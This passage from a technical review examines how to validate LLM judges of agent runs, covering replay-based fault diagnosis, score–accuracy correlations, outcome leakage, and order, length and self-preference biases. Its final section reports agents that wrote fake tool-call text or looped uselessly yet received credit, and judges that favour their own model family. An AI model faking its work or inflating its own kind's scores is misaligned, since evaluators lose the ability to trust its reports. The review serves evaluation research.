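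They used replay to look for a point of no return, a change to the customer database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. A judge's accuracy of 70% can therefore be much better than always naming the last step or no better, depending on how often the last step is the labelled one.

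### Correcting the step and running again

The direct way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and let the system continue from there. This is like resampling a reasoning step, except that the replacement is meant to fix a particular mistake. DoVer, a method from Ma and colleagues, automates this test.

DoVer divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one each time the system changes its plan. For each attempt, a model names a suspected error and writes a correction, either a new plan or a clearer instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the saved state at that point, inserts the correction and runs the rest of the task three times.

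DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents followed the correction and made more progress than before. If they did both in at least two runs, the diagnosis is partially validated. If they followed the correction without much progress, it is refuted. All other cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the correction.

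Ma and colleagues couldn't restore the original Who&When runs from their logs, so they reran the tasks and tested DoVer on the new failures. They also used easier questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench questions | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA questions | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
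| Easier GAIA questions | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 234 | 49 | 16 | 46 | 123 |

Only 21% of the proposed causes were fully validated. Among those that were either validated or refuted, about half were validated.

In one refuted diagnosis, the judge blamed a web-browsing agent for failing to find a file. The agent opened the file when DoVer told it to, but the run still failed. The agent had already opened the same file in the original run.

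The many inconclusive results reflect the agents' limits more than the judge's. In one case, the correction was to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent could only scroll one page at a time. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for this and improved the handling of PDFs, the agents used DoVer's corrections to solve three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

A validated diagnosis may be wrong, because a failed run sometimes succeeds on a second try. If the system has a 20% chance of recovering without help, a useless correction will lead to at least two successes in three runs about 10% of the time. DoVer doesn't run an unchanged copy for comparison. DoVer may also refute a correct diagnosis if the correction was poor or the run contained a second error. It relies on a model to decide whether the agents followed the correction and how much progress they made.

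Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the missing comparison. Their judge reads a failed run and chooses one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. They continue the run five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action, $a_t$. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

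If four of five runs succeed with the judge's replacement and one of five succeeds with the original action, the replacement has raised the success rate by 60 percentage points. The replacement can't contain a written plan, so the judge can't tell the agent how to finish the task.

The test used 62 failed runs by single agents in a simulated online shop, averaging 66 steps each. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that rarely succeeded when restarted without a correction. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Always naming the last step as the cause did not work in this test, and forcing a strong model to make its correction at that step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

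This result is stronger than DoVer's, but the tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison. It shows that current judges can often find a useful place to intervene, even in a fairly long run, though that place may not be where the original mistake was made. In the bridge example, changing the critic's approval to a correct objection might fix the answer just as well as correcting the searcher, and both repairs would get full credit.

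Rerunning the system helps less when answers are still scored against human labels. When Chen and colleagues let their method test its hypotheses by restarting the system, its step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been workable repairs that didn't match the label.

All these tests also depend on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed.

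Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, every copy matched the original run. The differences hadn't changed any final grades, but this test followed a fixed script, and a language model might have reacted differently to a failed tool. A developer can check for the same problem by restoring a run without any correction and comparing it with the original. Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the problem in this test.

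## Correlating scores with task accuracy

A developer who can grade final answers can check a judge without removing an agent or rerunning a step. The judge scores the traces, and the developer marks each run as right or wrong and computes the correlation between the scores and the results. This takes little work, but the meaning of the correlation depends on whether each data point is a system, a task or a single run.

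Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions. They get 40%, 60% and 80% right, and the judge's mean scores for them are 5, 6 and 7. The correlation between mean score and accuracy across the three systems is 1. But the judge may have given every run of the weakest system a 5, every run of the middle one a 6 and every run of the best a 7. Right and wrong runs of the same system would then have identical scores, so the AUC within each system would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

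When all 300 runs are pooled, the correlation is 0.33 and the AUC is 0.69. These modest values come entirely from differences between the systems, so they don't show that the scores can distinguish successful runs from failed ones within a system.

### Systems, tasks and runs

A developer can calculate the correlation at three levels:

- Across systems, each data point is one system's mean score and accuracy. A high correlation supports using the judge to choose between systems.
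- Across tasks, each point is one task, with a single system's mean score and success rate on it. A high correlation supports using the judge to predict which tasks need a human check.
- Across runs of one task, each point is one attempt by the same system. A high correlation supports using the judge to pick the best of several attempts. This level also comes closest to testing whether an intermediate output affected the result, because neither the system nor the task changes.

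A correlation over all runs mixes these levels. Let $S$ be a run's score, $Y$ its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $X$ the group it belongs to, such as its system or its task. Then

$$\text{Cov}(S,Y) = \text{Cov}\bigl(E[S \mid X],\, E[Y \mid X]\bigr) + E\bigl[\text{Cov}(S,Y \mid X)\bigr]$$

The first term on the right comes from differences between the groups' averages, and the second comes from differences within groups. For the three systems, the first term is 0.133 and the second is 0.

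Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses this decomposition to explain why a judge was poor at choosing among answers. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings of quality. The overall correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. Differences between answers to the same prompt therefore account for only about an eighth of the overall correlation. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would achieve.

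Part of the weakness came from the form of the judge's reply, since about two thirds of the pairs of answers had tied scores. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, while its separate ratings of the same pairs captured 21%. (The pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier.)

Judges that are accurate about individual runs tend to rank systems well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 combinations of a judging method and a model on agents that operate phones. The combinations' accuracy on individual runs had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with how well they ranked the agents. The most accurate combination produced success rates that had a correlation of 0.97 with human judgments across 24 agents. However, a judge can also rank systems well while judging individual runs inaccurately.

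### Agents that are nearly equal

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested judges on 25 customer-service agents built from 14 models with different randomness settings. Simulated customers brought the agents retail and airline problems, and a largely automatic check, mainly of the final database, determined whether the agent had solved each one. Four judges read the full transcripts, including tool calls, and scored the service from 1 to 7.

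Across all 25 agents, the judges' mean scores had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with the agents' success rates. Among the 11 most successful agents, the correlations were only 0.25 to 0.51. None of these lower correlations was statistically significant, but with 11 agents a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be significant.

Much of this drop is probably range restriction. Just as a judge's reliability falls when the outputs are nearly alike, its correlation with accuracy falls when the systems are nearly equal. If each mean score equals the agent's accuracy plus an independent error, the Pearson correlation is

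$$r = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the accuracies and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors. The 25 agents' success rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, but those of the top eleven have one of only about 6. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 7 points would get a correlation of 0.94 for all 25 agents and 0.65 for the top eleven. The success rates themselves have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so even a perfect judge couldn't be sure of matching their order.

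Bodhwani and colleagues also attribute the result to the agents being nearly equal, since the most capable judges did no better than the others. The way the judges scored OpenAI's agents may also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both ranked the three OpenAI agents highest, although two of them were only seventh and ninth by success. Without those three, the Opus judge's correlation within the top group rises from 0.48 to 0.81. The GPT-5.5 judge's rises only from 0.25 to 0.38, and eight agents are too few for a firm conclusion.

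The paper itself uses the term "range restriction" for a different result. The Opus judge ranked agents less well on airline problems (0.80) than on retail problems (0.95), and the paper notes that judges' scores covered a much narrower range on the airline problems. But the agents' success rates varied almost as much on the airline problems as on the retail ones, so the narrow range of scores seems to reflect the judges' failure to tell agents apart more than a lack of difference between the agents.

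For a developer choosing between two agents, how often a judge prefers the worse one matters more than the correlation. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the Opus judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time, compared with 0.9% for pairs that were further apart. Averaging all four judges' scores left the error rate at 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to rank pairs with very close scores cut the error rate to 14.8% but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

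Bodhwani and colleagues also had a judge rate the conversations as a customer would, without seeing the task or the tool calls. The individual ratings couldn't separate successful conversations from failed ones (AUC 0.49). But as in the example with three systems, the average ratings were still useful for comparing agents. They identified the better agent in about 90% of the pairs that differed by at least 10 points.

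Human raters had the same difficulty. Three people scored 150 conversations, and 57.5% of the ones they found satisfying had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. When the Opus judge scored the conversations as a customer would, its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings, but this close agreement was not evidence that it could recognise success.

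A new version of an agent is usually close to the old one, and it may also change the judge's error rate. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates the two effects. Let $J$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, both measured on the old version. If accuracy really changes by $D$, the judged success rate changes by

$$D_{\text{judged}} = J D + \delta$$

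where $\delta$ is the part due to the judge making different errors on the new version. Suppose the old version is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.6. The new version is right only 58% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. The judged success rate then rises from 66% to 69%, although accuracy has fallen.

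Li compared successive versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues, using the software's own tests as the standard. The judges' results had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test results. But in eight of 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish. Judges were also more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a more capable agent.

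### Judged reasoning across ten models

Those experiments scored complete runs or finished answers. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored intermediate reasoning and compared the scores with accuracy. They asked ten models to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms governed a simulated chemical reaction. In each of five rounds, the model chose the starting concentrations for an experiment, then learned how well each mechanism fitted all the data so far.

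Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of four steps. The judges saw how well each mechanism fit after the previous round, but not which mechanism was correct. Nearly all the models did well at updating their list of plausible mechanisms, and most did well at describing how those mechanisms differed. The models varied much more at designing an experiment to test the difference and predicting what each mechanism would produce.

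Across the ten models, the mean scores for experiment design had a Spearman correlation of 0.918 with accuracy after the fifth round. For prediction, the correlation was 0.736. The 95% intervals were wide, from 0.62 to 1.00 for design and from 0.22 to 0.96 for prediction.

These figures exclude the scores each judge gave its own model. In a separate check on reasoning from the third round, Kuroki and colleagues also excluded scores for other models from the judge's company. The correlation stayed at 0.924 for design and fell only from 0.778 to 0.766 for prediction. Self-preference therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, although there was no third judge from an unrelated company.

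The averages were much more reliable than the individual scores. In the third round, the two judges' scores for experiment design had a correlation of 0.98 across models but only 0.55 across individual pieces of reasoning, because averaging 40 pieces per model removes most of the noise. A developer could rely on these judges to compare how well different models design experiments, but not to choose the better of two designs by the same model.

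The definition of accuracy also favours experiment design. A model succeeds if the true mechanism best fits the data collected, regardless of what the model wrote. The choice of experiments therefore affects accuracy directly, while a written prediction can affect it only if it leads the model to choose a better experiment.

With only ten models, general ability could account for much of both correlations. A strong model is likely to write more specific predictions and choose better experiments, even if writing the predictions doesn't affect which experiments it chooses.

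### Questions the generating model usually gets wrong

In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the task constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. A model made at least 16 attempts at each of more than 15,000 questions in subjects including science and medicine. A judge then ranked sets of eight explanations without seeing which answer each supported, and the AUC measured how well the ranking separated right answers from wrong ones.

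The judge's AUC depended strongly on how often the generating model answered a question correctly. On questions the model almost always got wrong, the AUC was below 0.5, so the judge tended to score wrong answers above right ones. The AUC rose steeply as the share of correct attempts increased, with half of the total rise occurring by about 15%.

The ranking might simply have been easier for the judge when there were more right answers to choose from. To test this, Ji and colleagues repeated the analysis with sets that always contained two right and six wrong answers. The same pattern appeared, with the halfway point at about 12%. On questions that a model usually gets wrong, its wrong explanations seem hard to tell from right ones.

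This pattern doesn't always hold. When another model, Mimo v2.5, generated the answers without its optional reasoning, the AUC hardly changed with the share of right answers. With reasoning turned on, the AUC again rose steeply with that share. The average AUC was 0.849 in both cases, so the difference isn't visible in the average.

In the main experiment, the judge was least reliable on the questions where the generating model most needed help. But an unreliable judge can still be useful if the alternative is worse. Ji and colleagues compared the judge's top choice with a majority vote among the same eight answers:

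| Share of the model's attempts that were right | Change in accuracy from using the judge |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | +7.9 points |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | −3.2 points |

A majority vote nearly always fails when right answers are rare, so a judge that finds a few of them improves the result. When most answers are right, the vote is hard to improve on, and a fairly good judge can lower accuracy by overruling it. Rules that combined the votes with the judge's ranking did best overall, at about 71% accuracy, compared with 69% for the judge's top choice and 64% for the vote.

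A correlation from a test set with many easy questions can overstate how well the judge will do on hard ones. Calculating the AUC separately for easy and hard questions would reveal this.

### Outcome leakage

Outcome leakage alone can create a correlation between scores and accuracy. If a judge is shown that the answer was right and rates the plan higher for that reason, its scores will correlate with accuracy regardless of the plan's quality.

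Even mild leakage has a large effect. Suppose the critic's messages have nothing to do with whether the system succeeds, and the judge's scores for them have a standard deviation of 1. The system is right 70% of the time, and the judge adds one point to the critic's score whenever it is. The correlation between score and success is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{\sqrt{1 + 0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.42$$

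which a developer could easily take for moderate evidence that the judge recognises good critiques.

There seem to be no direct measurements of how much seeing a run's outcome affects a judge's scores for intermediate outputs. The closest evidence is that *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found an effect from earlier scores, which warning the judge didn't reduce. Telling a judge to ignore the outcome is therefore probably not enough, and removing the outcome from what the judge reads is safer.

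Even with the grade removed, a trace can reveal the result. It may end with a passed test, an apology to the user or a message that the agent ran out of steps. A capable judge can also solve the problem itself and see that the final answer is wrong. CaSE removes most of these clues by hiding every step after the one being graded, but this also hides how other agents used that step.

A developer can measure the leakage by having the judge score the same traces twice, once with a note that the run succeeded and once with a note that it failed. If the planner's mean score is 8 with the first note and 6.5 with the second, the stated outcome alone accounts for a 1.5-point difference. This test measures how much being told the result changes the judge's scores, but it doesn't detect what the judge infers from the trace.

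None of this matters if the score is meant to measure the outcome. The judges in GAUGE needed to see whether the customer's problem had been solved, and ratings that ignored the outcome were useless for individual conversations.

### Task difficulty and length

Scores and accuracy will correlate across tasks of varying difficulty even if the judge can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. Easy tasks tend to produce both tidy traces and right answers, while on hard ones the searcher tries several dead ends, the solver hedges, and the answer is more often wrong. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which collects 415,470 results from 17 sets of agent tasks, treats difficulty as a variable that can influence both whether agents succeed and which strategies they use. Even an excellent plan will fail on a task that looks difficult only because its environment makes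 success impossible, a possibility the paper also notes.

One remedy is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely scores $S$ and accuracy $A$ are related after accounting for difficulty $D$:

$$r_{SA \cdot D} = \frac{r_{SA} - r_{SD}\, r_{AD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SD}^2)(1 - r_{AD}^2)}}$$

Suppose scores and accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.7 with task difficulty. The partial correlation between scores and accuracy, controlling for difficulty, is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so difficulty explains nearly all of the original correlation. Other systems' failure rates on the same tasks are a reasonable measure of difficulty, although a task's difficulty can differ between systems.

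Comparing several runs of the same task is better, because it keeps difficulty constant without the need to measure it. But only tasks with both right and wrong runs provide any information. If the hypothetical four-agent system always gets the same 70 questions right and the same 30 wrong, repeated runs give the developer nothing to compare.

Length can also distort the correlation between scores and accuracy. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test for agents, success generally fell as runs became longer, but judges may favour long answers. *MM-OPERA* (2025), which tests models on associations between images or texts, found a correlation of 0.376 between the length of a response and its score, and 0.291 when the judge scored the reasoning process instead. This isn't clear evidence of bias, because good answers may also need more detail. But if a judge rewards length and long runs tend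 to fail, length will hide a real relationship between scores and accuracy rather than create a false one.

Controlling for length can also remove part of an agent's real effect. If a good plan helps the system succeed by preventing ten useless searches, the shorter run is part of what the plan achieved. Comparing only runs of equal length would make the planner look less useful than it is. Controlling for task difficulty doesn't cause this problem, because the planner can't change how hard the task is.

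### Two systems without an accuracy correlation

A system that uses a judge's scores to improve itself should be a good place to test whether those scores follow accuracy. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for scientific computing tasks. Mimosa designs a team of agents for a task, runs it and has Claude Opus 4.5 score the run on four criteria, including collaboration and the plausibility of the answer. It then changes one part of the design, such as an agent's prompt, and keeps the change if the average score rises. This continues for up to ten rounds.

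Separate programs checked whether the final output was correct, without using the judge's scores. Across 102 tasks, the search raised the success rate from 32.4% to 43.1% with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18.6% to 21.6% with GPT-4o. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 31.3% to 30.3%. The DeepSeek result suggests that the judge's scores were of some use, but each version ran only once, and the other two changes were differences of a few tasks.

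Legrand and colleagues leave the correlation between the judge's scores and success on individual tasks to future work. The scores of the designs Mimosa keeps can't establish this correlation, because the search discards any change that lowers the score. A better test would grade every design Mimosa tried for a task, including those it rejected, and check whether higher-scoring designs succeeded more often on that task.

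In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) planned to compare three measures in debates between agents: the probabilities that the debating agents assigned to their own words, a judge's scores for their reasoning, and the accuracy of the final answer. In each debate, one agent, the Constructor, argues for a position, another, the Auditor, looks for flaws, and a third gives the final answer. The planned comparison covered essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions.

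The paper reports none of the planned correlations with accuracy. Its experiments cover only essay scoring and compare the agents' confidence with the judge's scores. The average correlation was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many measures of confidence and reported the strongest correlation in each case. Confidence also predicted which arguments the judge would flag for a critical failure, with an AUC of 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor. But the flags were the judge's opinions, so these results don't show that confident arguments led to more accurate essay scores.

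### Why a clean correlation is not enough

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems. The invented system answers the bridge question 100 times, and the judge doesn't know which runs succeeded. In 70 runs, the searcher finds the right year and the solver gives it as the answer. In the other 30, the searcher finds nothing and the solver guesses wrong. The critic writes a clear, specific review when there is a source to discuss and a vague one when there isn't, so the judge gives the review an 8 in the successful runs and a 5 in the others.

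The correlation between the critic's score and success is 1. But if the solver never changes its answer after reading the review, the review has no effect, and removing the critic still leaves 70 right answers. The score and success correlate because the searcher's result determines both the quality of the review and the accuracy of the answer.

An essential agent's scores can also have no correlation with task accuracy. If the searcher always found the year and always got a 6, its score would be the same in right and wrong runs, so a correlation couldn't be calculated. Removing the searcher could still cause most runs to fail.

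Testing whether a step matters requires changing it, and Kuroki and colleagues came close to this by instructing nine of the models to carry out the four reasoning steps explicitly. The judges' scores for prediction rose for all nine. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every 95% interval included zero, though the intervals leave room for a modest benefit. The higher scores therefore came with no detectable gain in accuracy, even though prediction scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.736 across models under the original instructions.

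## Biases that change scores without changing importance

A judge's score can depend on features unrelated to an agent's work, such as the length of its message or the model that wrote it. These effects are biases if they consistently push scores in one direction. The standard list comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which described preferences for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and, more tentatively, for a judge's own answers.

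To detect a bias, an evaluator changes only one feature of the output and has the judge score it again. This takes much less compute than ablation because it doesn't require rerunning the agents.

### Order

A judge that compares two answers may choose one because it comes first or because it comes second. Showing the judge the same pair in both orders tests for this bias. If it chooses the answer in the same position both times, the order decided the verdict.

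*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, measured the accuracy of eight judges (four Qwen3 models of different sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax M2) on four datasets. It tested their biases on only one of the datasets, LLMBar, whose designers made the worse answer in each pair look better on the surface. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.957 across the eight), but the newest MiniMax release was the least consistent of the four.

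The share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped doesn't show which position a judge favors. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and its verdict changes on 20. If it chose the answer shown first both times in all 20 pairs, it chose the first position in 60% of the 200 comparisons. If it chose the answer shown first both times in 10 of those pairs and the answer shown second both times in the other 10, it chose the first position in half of the comparisons, even though the same number of verdicts changed.

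Norman and colleagues measured how far this share was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had predicted that three newer reasoning models would stay within 5 points of 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 didn't.

Judges also differ in which position they prefer. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, judges on average favoured the first answer on every criterion and in all five languages. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38. A developer therefore can't correct for order without testing the particular judge.

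(The software can produce the same pattern. In the audit's debate experiment, the program recorded any first-round reply it couldn't read as a vote for the first answer.)

The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. This removes the effect of position but can expose another bias. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested the remedy with 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of paired answers. Averaging raised accuracy on seven sets but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on the eighth, LLMBar, because position bias had partly hidden a preference for longer answers.

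The order of messages in a trace is harder to change. In the invented system, the critic always speaks after the solver, and the trace would make no sense with their messages reversed. A developer can still score each agent in a separate request, so that its score doesn't also depend on its position in a list.

### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer text even when the extra words add nothing. The audit tested for it by adding the same harmless, generic padding to answers. The measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so stronger judges were again less biased, though the bias did not disappear.

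Outside a padding test, longer answers are often better, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a mistake. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compares judges' preference for length with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them 2.0 points less. Leaving out the three least valid judges raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points. A low length bias doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that chose at random would have none.

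Longer output can also score lower. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored customer-service agents from 1 to 5 for how fairly they handled complaints. Among conversations about the same complaint, after adjusting for differences between agents, those in which the agent wrote twice as much scored about 0.2 points lower. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length than a padding test, because an agent may write more when a conversation is going badly.

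In the four-agent system, the critic has a mean score of 7, and removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose the developer asks for more thorough reviews, and the critic makes the same points in 800 words instead of 100. If the judge adds half a point each time the length doubles, the critic's score rises to 8.5. But the solver still doesn't use the reviews, so accuracy is 70% with or without the critic, and the critic's ablation loss remains zero.

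The critic now ranks above the planner, which scores 8, and well above the searcher. The searcher scores 6, although removing its one-line replies lowers accuracy by 15 points. The Spearman correlation between the four scores and the ablation losses falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Correcting the length bias would only restore it to 0.4, because the critic would still score 7 for well-written reviews that change nothing.

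Judging answers in both orders doesn't correct for length bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a majority vote over both orders left accuracy at 0.61, while estimating the effect of length and subtracting it raised accuracy to 0.85. In another test, a correction for length and formatting raised agreement with people from 0.58 to 0.86 on pairs where length was misleading, and made no difference on ordinary pairs. That correction used human labels, which a developer would have to collect. It would probably also have to be judge-specific, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias varies between model families and warns that a correction tuned for one may not work for another.

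Telling the judge to ignore length and position is easier but less effective. When Mukherjee and Sitaram tried this with six judges on four datasets, accuracy rose from 0.568 to 0.617. Averaging over both orders gave 0.600.

### Rating scales and panels

The audit also examined granularity, roughly how much a judge's verdicts depend on the number of steps in the rating scale. It found that stronger judges were less sensitive to granularity, but gives no figure. A developer can check a judge's sensitivity by having it score the same messages out of 5 and out of 10. If the planner scores higher than the critic on one scale and lower on the other, the difference between them is too small to act on.

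A panel of judges doesn't reliably remove these biases, because judges tend to err on the same items. The MiniMax models' repeated votes varied more than the Qwen3 models', but their errors were still correlated at 0.66 to 0.71. On LLMBar, predictions of a panel's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points assuming independent errors, and by 0.8 points using the measured correlation.

Those panels consisted of one model sampled several times. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. A mixed panel can cancel out a bias that runs in opposite directions, such as when one judge prefers the first answer and another prefers the second, but not a bias that all its judges share.

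### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text from its own model, or a related one, too highly. It is harder to measure than order or length bias because the judge's model may have written the better answer. Researchers therefore have several judges score the same outputs and check whether a judge rates its own model's work higher than the others do.

Ng and colleagues had seven models act as service agents handling complaints about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. Four of the models also acted as judges. The raw scores weren't comparable across judges, because some judges gave higher scores to every agent. The Qwen judge gave the Qwen agent an average of 4.25 out of 5, while the DeepSeek judge gave it 3.14, but the Qwen judge also scored every other agent higher than the DeepSeek judge did.

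To correct for this, Ng and colleagues subtracted each judge's mean score, $\mu_j$, and divided by the standard deviation of its scores, $\sigma_j$. They then compared the result with the average of the other three judges:

$$\text{advantage} = z_{ij} - \frac{z_{ia} + z_{ib} + z_{ic}}{3}, \qquad z_{ij} = (s_{ij} - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s score for conversation $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the standardised score, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the other three judges. If a judge with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a conversation 3.5, the standardised score is 1. If the other judges' standardised scores average 0.7, the advantage is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$.

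All four judges gave their largest average advantage to their own model:

| Judge | Advantage for its own model | Next-largest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.07 (Qwen3-32B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.05 (GPT-4o mini) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.13 (GPT-5) |
| GPT-5 | 0.09 | 0.07 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) |

The evidence that judges favour their own agents is strongest for Llama and Qwen. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek judges favoured each other's agents almost as much as their own, and every judge rated those two agents the best. The higher scores from these two judges may therefore reflect good service that the other judges missed. GPT-5 also didn't favour its whole family, since it scored GPT-4o mini significantly lower than the other judges did.

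These biases hardly affected the ranking of the agents. All four judges ranked the same four agents highest, in the same order, and their rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place. Bodhwani and colleagues measured a same-family preference of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, but it did not change how closely the judges' rankings agreed. A bias of this size matters less when the differences between agents are larger.

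*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found stronger self-preference when eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own model's answer 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did. Every judge did this, including those whose own answers were among the weakest. Knowing which model wrote each answer didn't explain the effect, so removing the models' names probably won't eliminate it.

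Judges can be biased for or against models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.80% and 2.63%, but a Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model down by 2.78%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour unrelated models that behave like them, so a judge from a different company isn't necessarily neutral.

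Self-preference matters most when the agents in one system run on different models. If all four agents run on the judge's own model, self-preference will probably raise their scores by similar amounts and leave their order roughly the same. But a developer may use an expensive model for the solver, a cheap one for the searcher and a third for the critic. If the critic runs on the judge's model and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an advantage of 0.27 standard deviations adds about 0.4 points to the critic's score, which is enough to put it ahead of an agent that deserves 0.3 points more.

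The same bias can make an upgrade look better than it is. If the developer switches the searcher to the judge's model and the searcher's score rises by 0.4 points, it may be no better at finding facts.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a model family that none of the agents use. If that isn't possible, the developer can use several judges and leave out each judge's scores for its own family. Different agents will then have different judges, so the developer should standardise each judge's scores first. Otherwise an agent could gain an advantage just because its strictest judge was left out.

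### Trust in what an agent says it did

A judge may also give an agent credit for work the agent only appears to have done. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in runs by 42 models on tasks such as searching the web, analysing tables and writing files. A judge was involved in 4,096 of the scores and saw the task, a summary of the agent's actions, the final files and a rubric.

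Simple rules flagged 182 positive scores that had little evidence behind them, for example because the agent had written no file or used no tool. A second judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.6, then checked these runs against the full record. It found 143 of the scores unsupported, and Liu and colleagues changed them to zero. They sorted the cases into five patterns:

| Pattern | What the judge gave credit for | Scores |
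|---|---|---|
| Deadlock loop | The agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of context | 86 |
| Rubric leakage | The correct answer was in the rubric, not in the agent's work | 26 |
| Pseudo-tool call | The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but did nothing | 20 |
| Output instability | The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| Timeout with credit | The agent ran out of time | 4 |

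An agent had to find out which disease killed the author of a pictured book and save the answer in a file. It wrote a pseudo-tool call, a line that resembled a command to save the correct answer. The judge gave it full marks, although no command ran and no file appeared.

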